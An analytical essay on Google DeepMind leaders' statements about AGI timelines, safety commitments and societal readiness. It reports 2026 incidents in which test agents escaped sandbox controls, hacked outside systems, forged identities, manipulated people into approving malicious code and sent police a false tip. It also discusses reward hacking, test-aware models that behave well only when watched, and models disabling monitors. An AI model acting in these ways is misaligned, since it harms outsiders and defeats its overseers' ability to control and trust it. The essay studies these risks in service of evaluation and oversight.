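# What Google DeepMind's leaders say about readiness for AGI, and how it compares with the record

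## Who speaks for Google DeepMind, and what "ready" can mean

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It makes Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features in its search engine. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in April 2023 with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, as SecurityWeek recounts in *CISO Conversations*.

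The founders aimed for human-level AI from the start. McDowell (2026), introducing a conversation with Hassabis at Stanford's business school, quotes the plan Hassabis took to investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." The early work used games as a testing ground. One program learned to play Atari games from only the pixels on the screen, though for some months it could not win a point at Pong. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, later earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Google Brain's best-known contribution, in the history on Google DeepMind's website, is the Transformer, the 2017 design that underlies almost all large language models.

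Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand". He and his colleagues also say that the world is not prepared for it. To check such statements against what Google has done, it helps to know who is speaking, what they mean by "ready", and whether the statement commits anyone to act.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. News reports define it more loosely. A Euronext story about the laboratory, for example, describes computers that "in essence become as smart as humans". Speakers also use different thresholds. Legg told the mathematician Hannah Fry in the podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* that he uses a scale from minimal to full AGI, with a separate forecast for each level. Two people at the same company can therefore give different dates for AGI simply because they define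 the term differently.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. As better models come out, the strongest Gemini model of one year may fall well behind the frontier by the next.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is a failure to do so. One mild and already familiar form is reward hacking. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores what a model does and strengthens whatever scores well. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to get a high score without doing the task. Safety researchers worry much more about the severe form, in which a highly competent system would have ambitious goals of its own.

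Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Google DeepMind tests, for example, whether its models could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Better alignment does not automatically remove this danger, because a model that faithfully follows its user's wishes is also more useful to someone who wants to hurt people.

### The speakers

Hassabis is Google DeepMind's best-known voice. Since 5 August 2026 he has been its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that works on human health. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change in two memos to staff, which they published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, described it as formalising a shift away from day-to-day management. The date of his remarks therefore matters,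 because he was running the laboratory as chief executive when he spoke in June 2026 but was advising the people who run it as chair when he spoke in September. Biographies have been slow to reflect the change, and in November the company's own website still listed him as CEO.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice-president, now runs the laboratory. He has been at DeepMind for 13 years, started its deep learning team, and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. He reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Legg is still at the laboratory as Chief AGI Scientist, but Suleyman has left. James Manyika works for Google itself rather than the laboratory, as a senior vice-president and President for Research, Labs, Tech & Society. He is listed under that title in his published conversation with Hassabis, *AI as the Ultimate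 Tool for Science* (2026).

Four people lead work on safety, security and governance, and they appear in the press far less often. Rohin Shah is head of AGI alignment and safety. His manager, Anca Dragan, began as head of safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the stage at which developers shape a trained model's behaviour. Shah told Rob Wiblin, in a June 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the move gave her "a significant amount of influence and power". John "Four" Flynn has been vice-president for security since May 2024, and his remit includes privacy. Allan Dafoe is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, according to GovAI, the research centre he founded and used to direct. Some biographies still give his older title, Director of Frontier Safety and Governance.

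### Three kinds of readiness

Technical readiness depends on whether the safety methods work. One method relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, the company's platform for writing about AGI, Shah and Dragan propose that people monitor this reasoning for signs of scheming and deception, and they urge developers to keep it readable. Whether this monitoring would still catch anything in a much more capable system is a technical question that no law or public debate can settle.

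Institutional readiness depends on bodies with enough knowledge and access to oversee AGI. Wiblin suggested central banks as a model. The public wants to avoid financial crises but can't inspect banks' books, so governments pay expensive experts to talk constantly with the banks. Shah replied that this was "almost exactly" what he would want for AI. Hassabis has asked for something similar in spirit. At Stanford he called for "smart regulation" that could keep pace with the technology, and in July 2026 he wanted "urgent action" before AGI arrives, as TechRadar reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

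Societal readiness means that economies and publics can absorb the change AGI brings. Hassabis has said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. If he is even roughly right, a perfectly safe AGI controlled by a well-regulated company could still put many people out of work at once. In another essay on the DeepMind Institute's site, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies for managing such economic disruption.

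Shah is hopeful about one of these and gloomy about another. He told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment will probably not happen. The arguments he has seen convince him that it is plausible enough to justify his own career, but not that it is the default outcome. He grants that developers might well teach a model to deceive by accident. But they train models on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month at most, so he thinks a model would more naturally learn to cheat for a good score within that time than to pursue the much longer-term goals that taking over the world would require. He also expects many of the problems to show up early enough for researchers to work on them. He takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because his original worry was about overseeing systems whose arguments people struggle to follow, and he thought such systems had not yet arrived.

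Shah is much less sure about governance. He thinks alignment research resembles the research that makes models more capable, since both involve looking at what is going wrong now, forecasting a year or so ahead, and running experiments. If AI systems begin to do AI research and progress speeds up sharply, they could accelerate both, as long as the company is willing to spend computing power on safety. Governance takes different skills, which those systems may lack, and officials may not want to use AI for it anyway. Wiblin objected that several research groups were already planning to use AI for governance. Shah agreed, but called them a small fraction of governance as a whole and admitted that he did not know what to do about the rest.

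The two answers are consistent, but they depend on each other more than the division between them suggests. Shah's technical optimism is conditional on a company using scarce computing power for safety just when using it for capabilities would benefit it most. Whether the company does so depends partly on who is in a position to insist. Shah advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic. He says they care about safety but can do only a few things for it at a time, because Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once and a change that improves one tends to disturb others. If outside oversight is as far behind as he fears, part of the basis for his technical optimism is weaker too.

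### How far a statement binds the company

A remark in an interview commits only the speaker, and only loosely. Shah opened his conversation with Wiblin by stressing that his opinions were "mine alone" and did not represent Google or Google DeepMind. Wiblin replied that the official version might sound more like a press release. He has a point, since an interview can be the best evidence of what a well-placed person believes, though it doesn't show what the company will do.

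A signed essay is a little firmer, since the author chose the words and readers can hold the author to them. The DeepMind Institute has been the main venue for such essays since 16 September 2026, when *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) described it as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers. Legg, Manyika and Hassabis signed the opening essay, but the institute says its pieces are conversation starters and "should not be read as Google's official view". Hassabis's essay there on how to test frontier models, which he had first posted on X, is therefore a proposal from Alphabet's chief scientist that Google has not promised to follow.

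An official statement may not contain a promise. Pichai spoke for Google in the August memo that the company published on its blog, where he wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work." Staff could take direction from that, but an outsider could not check a year later whether Google had kept its word.

A research paper exposes its authors in another way, because colleagues elsewhere can examine the evidence and the reasoning. The most important one here is "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", which Shah and 29 co-authors at Google DeepMind released in April 2025. One of them, Samuel Albanie, discussed it at length with Daniel Filan in episode 45 of the podcast AXRP (2025). The paper is a good guide to what the safety staff think is worth doing, but it does not commit Google to doing it, and Shah gives an example of why a company might not want such a commitment. He recalls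 that two or three years ago many researchers favoured adding more writing about alignment to the data from which models first learn, so that the models could later help with alignment research. Opinion has since nearly reversed, because such writing may introduce a model to the character of a malicious AI, which it might then adopt, and may also teach it the details of the safeguards against it. A company that had committed itself to the earlier advice would still have to follow it.

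A published framework represents the company's position rather than that of a list of authors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains its rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding to what it finds. The company wrote these rules and can change them. Critics called the first version weak, and Shah recalls their complaint that the word "commit" appeared nowhere in it. He thinks the omission was a strength. He contrasts it with the approach of Anthropic, a rival developer, which used strong language of commitment in the first version of its equivalent policy and later softened it. Wiblin adds that Anthropic mostly dropped the term after the interview. Shah says Google's managers are "very paranoid about commitments" and ask of every public statement whether they are prepared to keep doing what it describes, so he finds their words easier to trust.

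Shah is judging his own employer, so his observation deserves some discount. It supports reading Google's documents literally, including their hedges, but it gives no reason to think that the rules are demanding enough. A company can have a good record of keeping its promises because it promises little.

Commitments to governments rank highest. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Governments can ask Google for an explanation if it falls short, and Google cannot amend the shared text on its own. But the commitments are voluntary and set no penalty, so a government that thinks Google has broken them would have to rely on publicity and political pressure.

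Shah doubts that voluntary promises bind at all. He says a company that publishes a post saying "we commit to doing X" will get out of it if it later wants to. Wiblin argued that commitments can help people resist future temptation and let rival companies coordinate, which might slow a race between them. He added that they give outsiders something definite to campaign for, whereas "we will do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be" is no use to a person who does not already trust the company. Shah accepted that some promises, such as giving qualified auditors access, were better than others, but he thought even these could backfire. For example, an outside evaluator with weaker security than Google's might leak the results of weapons tests.

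The disagreement is largely about enforcement. Shah's best evidence, Anthropic's retreat, concerns a promise that the company could withdraw by publishing a new version, and he limits his claim to "the current political climate". A statute with penalties would be different, though he distrusts fixed rules there too, because clever people find ways round them and rules strict enough to prevent that impose huge burdens. He would prefer knowledgeable outsiders to examine what the companies actually do, ideally third-party auditors with real access who publish their findings with the sensitive parts removed. Failing that, he favours scorecards such as AI Lab Watch. Zach Stein-Perlman runs it alone, in perhaps half his working time, and reads the companies' governance documents and safety reports sentence by sentence.

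## The claim that society is not ready for AGI

In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis said "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that he also likened some people in his field to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. This was advice to developers, but his later claim that society is not ready concerns everyone else as well.

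### From "hopefully, in time" to "early warning shots"

In 2024, Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's own podcast that he was glad officials were starting to understand AI and countries were setting up AI safety institutes while the stakes were still fairly low. He worried mainly that rules would become outdated, since any written five years earlier would have been designed for something quite different from the systems people were using in 2024.

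He sounded less sure of the timing in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed him around the time of the Paris AI summit. He said AGI mattered too much to be left to "one set of people". He wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to come together, "hopefully, in time", but had no specific plan for this.

The best-known version of the claim dates from April 2025, when TIME asked Hassabis what kept him up at night. Windows Central quoted his answer as "AGI is coming and I'm not sure society is ready." NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) left out "I'm not sure" in its headline, which quoted him as saying "AGI Is Coming, Society's Not Ready", and many readers will have taken his doubt as a firm judgment. In the same month he told the American television programme 60 Minutes that even people in the field found it hard to keep up with the advances,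 according to CBS News.

In January 2026, he was more specific about his concerns. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked how confident he was that governments understood the scale of the change. According to the Forum's transcript, he answered that nowhere near enough work was going on. He said he kept meeting economists who were not thinking about what would happen after AGI, and he did not know whether the right institutions existed to share out the new wealth. He still thought AGI was five to ten years away, which he said "isn't a lot of time".

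In the Stanford conversation that McDowell introduced in June, Hassabis said that "we don't have long to prepare". He had said at a Google event that week that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", and he explained that he used the phrase because society needed to hear it. He used "singularity" to mean the era around the arrival of AGI, a milder sense than that of others, who use it for a point at which AI improves itself faster than humans can understand or control. He spoke up because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had become useful in people's daily work, and because several other things he had thought further off were coming together.

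He had also called agents a "practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Several incidents involving agents followed over the next few months, and 刘 (2026) lists them in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal security test had got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They had then broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached a limited amount of private data. Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations without permission. A model had also forged online identities and tried to manipulate people into approving malicious code. On 10 October Anthropic reported that Claude, during a test on randomly chosen web pages, had sent the Philadelphia police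 a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site's spam filter caught the tip.

Four days later, at a summit in Dublin, Hassabis called the hacks "early warning shots". The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) has the fullest English quotation. In it, he says that today's systems "aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major", but that incidents could become major "looking into next year and the next couple years" unless the industry, individual companies and governments do more to secure the systems.

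The incidents partly support him. They show that the barriers around a test can fail and that the damage can then reach outsiders. But as 刘 notes, many of the incidents began in tests that researchers had set up, so they do not show that agents can mount uncontrolled attacks of their own. The failed barriers also belonged to AI developers, so the hacks are better evidence that the industry is unready than that society is.

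### The argument

Put in order, the remarks make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI is a few years away.
2. Its effects will be very large and will come quickly.
3. Laws, economies and ways of life adapt more slowly than that.
4. So preparation must start now, and people other than technologists must do much of it.

If a large change is close and adaptation is slow, it makes sense to begin early, but those premises don't show who should do the work. Hassabis has two other reasons for bringing in outsiders. The first is their expertise. At Stanford he called the technology and its safety "just one piece of this" and asked for economists, social scientists and people from the humanities, even for a new Keynes. The second is fairness. He said it would not be right for a few people, companies or nations to take the benefits, and engineers have no special standing to decide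 how everyone else should share them.

### How near, and to what

The lowest level on Legg's scale, "minimal AGI", asks fairly little. In StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of his December 2025 podcast, he defines it as an artificial agent whose mental abilities cover at least what "people can typically do". Hassabis asks for all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He told the podcaster Harry Stebbings, in a transcript on Versolexis, that he puts the bar there because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. The launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, which both men help to direct, defines AGI in nearly the same way, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. (The company's April 2025 safety paper uses yet another definition, which compares AI with highly skilled adults.)

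The word "typically" matters a lot here. People do not typically discover general relativity, but a human mind did discover it, so a system with all the capabilities of the human mind should be able to do the same. Hassabis has turned this into what he calls the Einstein Test, which Kanchwala describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. TIME reported a mathematical counterpart in 2025, in which the system would have to both solve a longstanding hypothesis and come up with an important new one.

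The Einstein Test is specific, but it would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a system might fail because it had too little data rather than because it lacked ability. The test also measures one very rare ability, which Hassabis takes as a sign of the rest, but a system that passed might still be unable to do many of the ordinary things that people do.

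The forecasts have moved as follows.

| When | Who | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | 50% by the end of the decade; also "five to 10 years" | About 2030, or 2031–2036 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
| September 2026 | Legg | 50% for minimal AGI by 2028 | 2028 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

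Hassabis gave the October figure to the Wall Street Journal, saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The middle of his new range is more than a year earlier than the 2030 he gave at Stanford, so his estimate moved within months by about as much as his stated margin of error. This suggests that planners should allow for a wider range than he does, though the new date may still be right.

It is also not very clear why Hassabis changed his forecast. In January he thought one or two ingredients might still be missing, above all the ability to come up with a new question or theory rather than solve an existing problem. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that nobody had yet solved continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) connects the October forecast partly with Isomorphic Labs, which raised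 $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. Success in designing drugs is weak evidence about general intelligence. The usefulness of agents, which he had stressed at Stanford, is more relevant.

Industry leaders disagree about how much time is left before AGI. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed in a Financial Times interview, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, under which AGI can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He kept his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, which is at most two years from December 2026. Hassabis estimates that two to three years are left, counting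 from October.

Hassabis gives almost the same date as Legg, although his test for AGI is much harder. Perhaps AI will reach ordinary competence and Einstein's kind of invention within about a year of each other. More likely, the two forecasts have different bases, since Legg has kept an old estimate while Hassabis has kept revising his.

Hassabis's strict definition of AGI is the wrong one to plan by for most kinds of preparation. An insurer could stop hiring claims clerks long before any machine could have discovered general relativity, and agents have already broken into other companies' systems, though no one at Google DeepMind called them AGI. Someone who doubts that AI will match Einstein by 2029 may be right and still have good reason to prepare. The first premise therefore requires only systems capable enough to disrupt work or security, not AGI as Hassabis defines it, and systems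 that can disrupt security already exist.

### How fast the effects come, and how slowly institutions move

Hassabis bases the second premise on his comparison with the Industrial Revolution. At Stanford he multiplied ten times the impact by ten times the speed to get a hundred, and said that even this was probably an underestimate. He offered the figure to help people grasp the size of the change, not as the result of a calculation. It is not a reliable forecast, because there is no agreed way to measure the Industrial Revolution's impact.

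Economists tend to ask Hassabis where AI's effect is in GDP, and he says their scepticism astounds him. They have a better case than he allows. At Davos, Beddoes pointed out that the studies she had seen found no discernible effect on the labour market. Hassabis expected roughly the next five years to follow the normal pattern for a breakthrough technology, with some jobs disappearing and perhaps more valuable ones replacing them. He did think junior hiring was starting to slow, but he expected the world to enter "uncharted territory" only after AGI. His October forecast puts AGI well inside those five years, which makes the period of normal adjustment he described in January much shorter.

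AGI could still exist for some time before most people felt its effects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point alongside Hassabis at Davos. He thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer, but gave a range of one to five years for the loss of half of entry-level office jobs. He expected a lag because employers take time to replace people and workers find other things to do. If he is right, governments have somewhat longer to prepare for unemployment than the AGI forecasts suggest. They don't have that extra time to prepare for security risks, because a capable agent can do damage as soon as someone runs it.

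The slowness of institutions is the best supported of the three premises, at least for regulation. Hassabis said at Stanford that a rule from two years ago would now be "ancient history" and almost certainly the wrong one. He added that leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of checks, because progress was faster than understanding. But this also makes the conclusion harder to act on, because if any rule written today will soon be wrong, it is hard to see how a legislature could help by starting early.

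Hassabis ran into this difficulty in October. In Dublin he warned of serious incidents unless governments and companies did more, and within about a week the Wall Street Journal quoted him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala thought the two remarks were in tension. They are compatible if preparing means building a body that can write and change rules, rather than writing the rules now. Hassabis asked for roughly that in Dublin, calling for a certification process "proportionate with the risks as we see it" that could change quickly as the technology did. His July essay had proposed an American body to test the most capable models. But a flexible body still needs legal powers, which a legislature would have to grant before the science was settled.

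### What would count as ready

Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI with a cut-off year and a known right answer. In these interviews and speeches, neither he nor Legg proposes a comparable test of whether society is ready. "Not ready" covers at least four problems, and some would be much easier to measure than others.

He raises jobs and distribution most often. He thinks AGI could bring a world of plenty that needs a new kind of economic system, and he told the Stanford audience that "we really need answers now and concrete things and actions to be taken". A government could test its readiness in this area without knowing when AGI will come. Regulators already ask banks to show that they would survive a severe recession. A finance ministry could similarly work out what would happen to household incomes and tax receipts if a fifth of office jobs disappeared within two years, then publish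 the result. The government would be ready if the existing system, or a law already passed, kept incomes from collapsing. The exercise could also test the eleven policies that Jacobs and Imas evaluate for the DeepMind Institute, but those policies won't prepare anyone until a government adopts some of them.

Security is easier to measure, and the events of 2026 provide a baseline. One could count how often agents escape their test environments and how long developers take to notice. The time to notice matters because Anthropic found its three July cases only when it reviewed its records. In Dublin, Hassabis suggested borrowing from biology and the nuclear industry, where people already handle dangerous materials under strict controls. He set no target, such as a maximum number of escapes or a deadline for reporting one.

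Hassabis said certification has to be proportionate and quick to change, which is close to a testable standard for regulation. One could ask how many weeks pass between the discovery of a new danger and a new requirement for developers, and whether the certifying body can refuse a certificate. He did not put numbers on this either. He supported an international standards body in Dublin, but he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar limits, as InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reported, citing Reuters.

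Meaning and purpose trouble him most, and they are the hardest to measure. At Davos he said the economics might be easier to solve than the question of what people would live for once they no longer needed to work. He is optimistic. People already take up art and extreme sports for reasons that have little to do with money, and he expects them to explore the stars. Researchers could study people who already live comfortably without a job, such as retired people and heirs, but these people chose or expected that life and do not live in a society where nearly everyone shares it. A government can pass an unemployment law in advance, but it is doubtful that any society could be "ready" in this sense, because people will probably have to learn how to live without work by doing it.

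Without tests like these, the claim that society is not ready is hard to dispute or act on. Almost any country is unready for a change on the scale Hassabis describes, and nobody can tell from his remarks when it would have done enough to prepare. He partly recognises the problem. According to 澎湃新闻, he told the Journal that talking about risks without offering workable solutions was not enough, and that he thought about solutions a great deal.

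### Whose responsibility

One complaint about the claim is that it draws attention away from Google's responsibility for building AGI. Hassabis gave critics some support at Stanford when he said that technologists were already "taking it seriously" and that the rest of society had to start doing the same. On that account, the people who are behind are economists, philosophers and officials, who did not decide to build AGI and do not control when it arrives.

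He can fairly reply that he includes his own industry. In Dublin he named individual companies alongside governments, and at Stanford he said it was up to the industry to show real benefits and that he planned to "do my bit". Some of the work should also be done by others. Few critics of Google would want it to set tax policy or decide who receives an income. And a company that kept quiet about the coming disruption would deserve more blame than one that gave warning.

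The complaint is weak on jobs and distribution, because elected governments have the tools and the right to use them, but it is strong on security. The 2026 hacks came out of developers' own tests, and public preparation would not have kept those agents off the internet. Hassabis also gives everyone else a deadline, which his own industry largely sets, without saying what his company will do if they miss it. Developers should warn people, but their larger responsibility is how they act if the warning is ignored.

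A more cynical reading is that the warning is an advertisement. Investors and recruits who are told that a product will change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did hear praise for it as well as alarm. Hassabis suggested something similar about his competitors when he told the Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that "maybe there's some ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things". He didn't explain why listeners should exempt Google, which also sells AI and competes for the same staff.

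The evidence on motive is mixed. Hassabis has talked about AGI since he had almost no money and nothing to sell, which suggests that he believes what he says. Legg's refusal to announce that AGI has arrived is weak evidence of restraint, because the model in question was OpenAI's and Google lost nothing by denying that a rival had built AGI. A claim can also be both good advertising and true. Forecasts this short can soon be checked against events, and Amodei's is due first. Kanchwala recalls that in January 2025 Amodei said AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task within two to three years, and sensibly cautions that agreement between developers on a number does not prove it right.

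Beddoes made the bluntest objection at the end of the Davos session, when she told the two speakers that they "could do something about" AGI's timing. She had just suggested that everyone should hope for AGI to take a little longer, and Hassabis had said he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world.

Hassabis had answered earlier in the session that a slightly slower pace might be good, "so that we can get this right societally", but would require coordination. At Stanford he called the situation a prisoners' dilemma, in which a company that takes longer over safety loses ground to one that doesn't. This is a serious reply to the demand that Google stop alone, because society would gain little time if a rival reached AGI a few months later anyway. It is less persuasive as a reason to carry on exactly as before. If the years before AGI are as valuable as Hassabis says, even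 a few extra months would be worth something, and a company could offer to slow down if named rivals did the same.

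## The case for developing AGI by the scientific method

When asked about the dangers of AI, Hassabis often says that developers should build AGI as good scientists would, by forming hypotheses, testing them under controlled conditions and understanding each step before taking the next. If they did, it would matter less that society is unprepared, because developers would find many of the dangers before the public encountered them.

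### From a warning to a method

Hassabis's fullest account comes from his conversation with Manyika, who asked him what it means to use AI in science responsibly. Part of his answer was ordinary rigour in testing systems, in making claims about what they can do, and in considering the indirect effects of releasing them. He and Manyika also discussed applying the scientific method to AI itself. Researchers would study AI's limits, capabilities and risks, use what they learn to design guardrails, and keep monitoring and studying those guardrails. Hassabis contrasted this with a "hacker mentality of building first and asking questions later", though he granted that this attitude has its place and is "amazing for progress".

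Studying the guardrails may be the most demanding part. A developer that builds a filter to stop a chatbot from helping with nerve agents is predicting that people who want such help will fail to get it. A careful developer tests that prediction before release by hiring skilled people to try, and changes the filter if they succeed, while one that moves fast and breaks things releases the chatbot and leaves the testing to the public.

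Demis Hassabis at first only warned against moving fast, in TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (January 2023). DeepMind already had its own chatbot, Sparrow, and was considering a private trial later that year, because researchers still wanted to teach it to cite its sources. By October 2023 he was also proposing an alternative. Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023) covers a talk in Toronto in which he asked the field to "use the scientific method" instead of "the typical Silicon Valley thing" of fixing problems afterwards.

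Hassabis thinks this would work best in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hoped the best minds would eventually complete the final steps to AGI together in such a place (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). By June 2026, in the Stanford conversation that McDowell introduced, he was describing it as something he would have done "if I could have waved a magic wand". He thought scientists there would have criticised each other's ideas and understood each step. AGI would have come perhaps ten years later, but people would have had some of the benefits before then, because the researchers could have used parts of the work to make specialised systems like AlphaFold.

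Hassabis has never set out the full argument, but it seems to rest on four assumptions. The size of the risk has to be unknown, or there would be little to investigate. Experiments have to be able to reduce the uncertainty, and there has to be time to run them before dangerous systems exist. A developer that gets a worrying result also has to be able to act on it.

### How large the leaders say the risk is

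In May 2023 Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Someone could sign the statement whether they put the chance of extinction at one in two or one in a hundred, since even the lower chance would be reason enough for governments to work hard on it. Signing doesn't commit Google to anything. It shows that both founders take the possibility of extinction seriously, but not much about how likely either of them thinks it is.

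When Fridman asked Hassabis for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe, he declined to give a number, saying it would imply precision that nobody has. He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". A few months earlier, he had told Perrigo that very smart people, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagreed about whether advanced systems would seek power or deceive people. He took this to mean that researchers did not yet know enough to quantify the risk. He also saw some evidence that controlling such systems might be easier than the most pessimistic people feared.

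The disagreement is real, but it doesn't prove that everyone is equally ignorant, because one side may have better arguments. Hassabis accepts this on other subjects. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes his public quarrel in December 2025 with Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, who had called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS". Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", rather than concluding that the matter was unknowable.

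He also gives numbers for other uncertain things. In January 2026, for example, he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. The difference is partly excusable, because forecasters of AGI can draw on years of measured progress, but nobody has a record of past AGIs from which to estimate how often they cause disasters. Still, a wide range would convey his uncertainty better than no number, and it would let people see whether he had changed his mind. Shah has at least said that catastrophic misalignment will probably not happen, which implies a chance below 50%.

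The lack of a number matters most for what Hassabis calls "cautious optimism". He recommended it to Fridman in 2025, and in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July 2026, he called it "the sensible and correct strategy" when uncertainty is large and the stakes are high. But uncertainty and high stakes alone do not justify that strategy. Someone just as unsure might conclude that nobody should build AGI until the risk is better understood, since civilisation can recover from a delay but not from extinction.

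Hassabis seems to come down in favour of building AGI because he also believes that humanity badly needs AI. He told Perrigo that problems such as climate change and disease called for "the cavalry". This is a serious reason, because delaying AGI would delay its cures, and people would die in the meantime. But weighing those deaths against a catastrophe requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. The cures might well justify hurrying if the chance were one in a thousand, but it is hard to see how they could if it were one in ten and a slower route were safer. At Stanford, Hassabis said he would have preferred a route that took perhaps ten years longer, so he does not appear to think the benefits were too urgent to wait for.

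### A test that a model passes

Only some experiments can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator wants to know if a model would switch off the software that monitors it. She writes a hundred realistic office tasks, each with an easy opportunity to do so, and the model leaves the monitor alone every time. If the tasks are a fair sample of real use, then after *n* independent trials with no failures, she can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 3%. To get below one in a million, she would need about three million trials with no failures. That might be expensive, but more computing power would make it possible.

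More computing power does not help much when the next model is stronger. The first model may have left the monitor alone because it couldn't work out how to switch it off, in which case its hundred passes are no guide to a model that can. DeepMind's Pong program is a small example of how quickly this can change. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that after its months without a point it won one, which might have been luck, and was soon winning whole games. A tester who visited during the bad months would have reported, correctly, that it could not play Pong, and the report would soon have been useless. (The company's April 2025 paper assumes "approximate continuity", roughly that general AI will improve without large sudden jumps.)

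A model that can recognise a test is harder still to study. It might detect that the company in the task does not exist, or that the chance to misbehave is implausibly convenient. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, it will pass three million trials as easily as a hundred, and the 3/*n* rule will apply only to its behaviour in tests. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because a model rewarded for good behaviour in settings that looked like tests may just have learned to behave well in those settings. The monitoring that Shah and Dragan propose in their DeepMind Institute essay could help, since a model may write in its chain of thought that a task looks artificial, but it would miss a model that detected the test without writing that down.

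AlphaFold, which Hassabis often uses as his example of AI done well, had neither problem. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures over several decades, so the team had real answers to learn from, and proteins fold the same way whether or not someone is testing a program. When Hassabis chooses scientific problems for AI, he looks for plenty of data or a good simulator, and for a clear objective to maximise or minimise. There is little data on the safety of a future AGI, and no agreed measure of success. Scientists have made progress on subjects like that, but usually more slowly than the AlphaFold team did.

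### Controls, replications and stopping rules

Two standard scientific controls would still help. In the monitoring experiment, the evaluator could run the tasks twice, once as written and once with as many signs of a test removed as possible. If the model switches off the monitor more often in the second version, the first result was too favourable. She could also use a positive control, as chemists do when they check a test on a sample known to contain the substance. Her sample would be a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in secret. If the test misses that model, a pass by any other model is very weak evidence of good behaviour. Readers of a company's safety report can look for both controls, and have less reason to trust a clean result without them.

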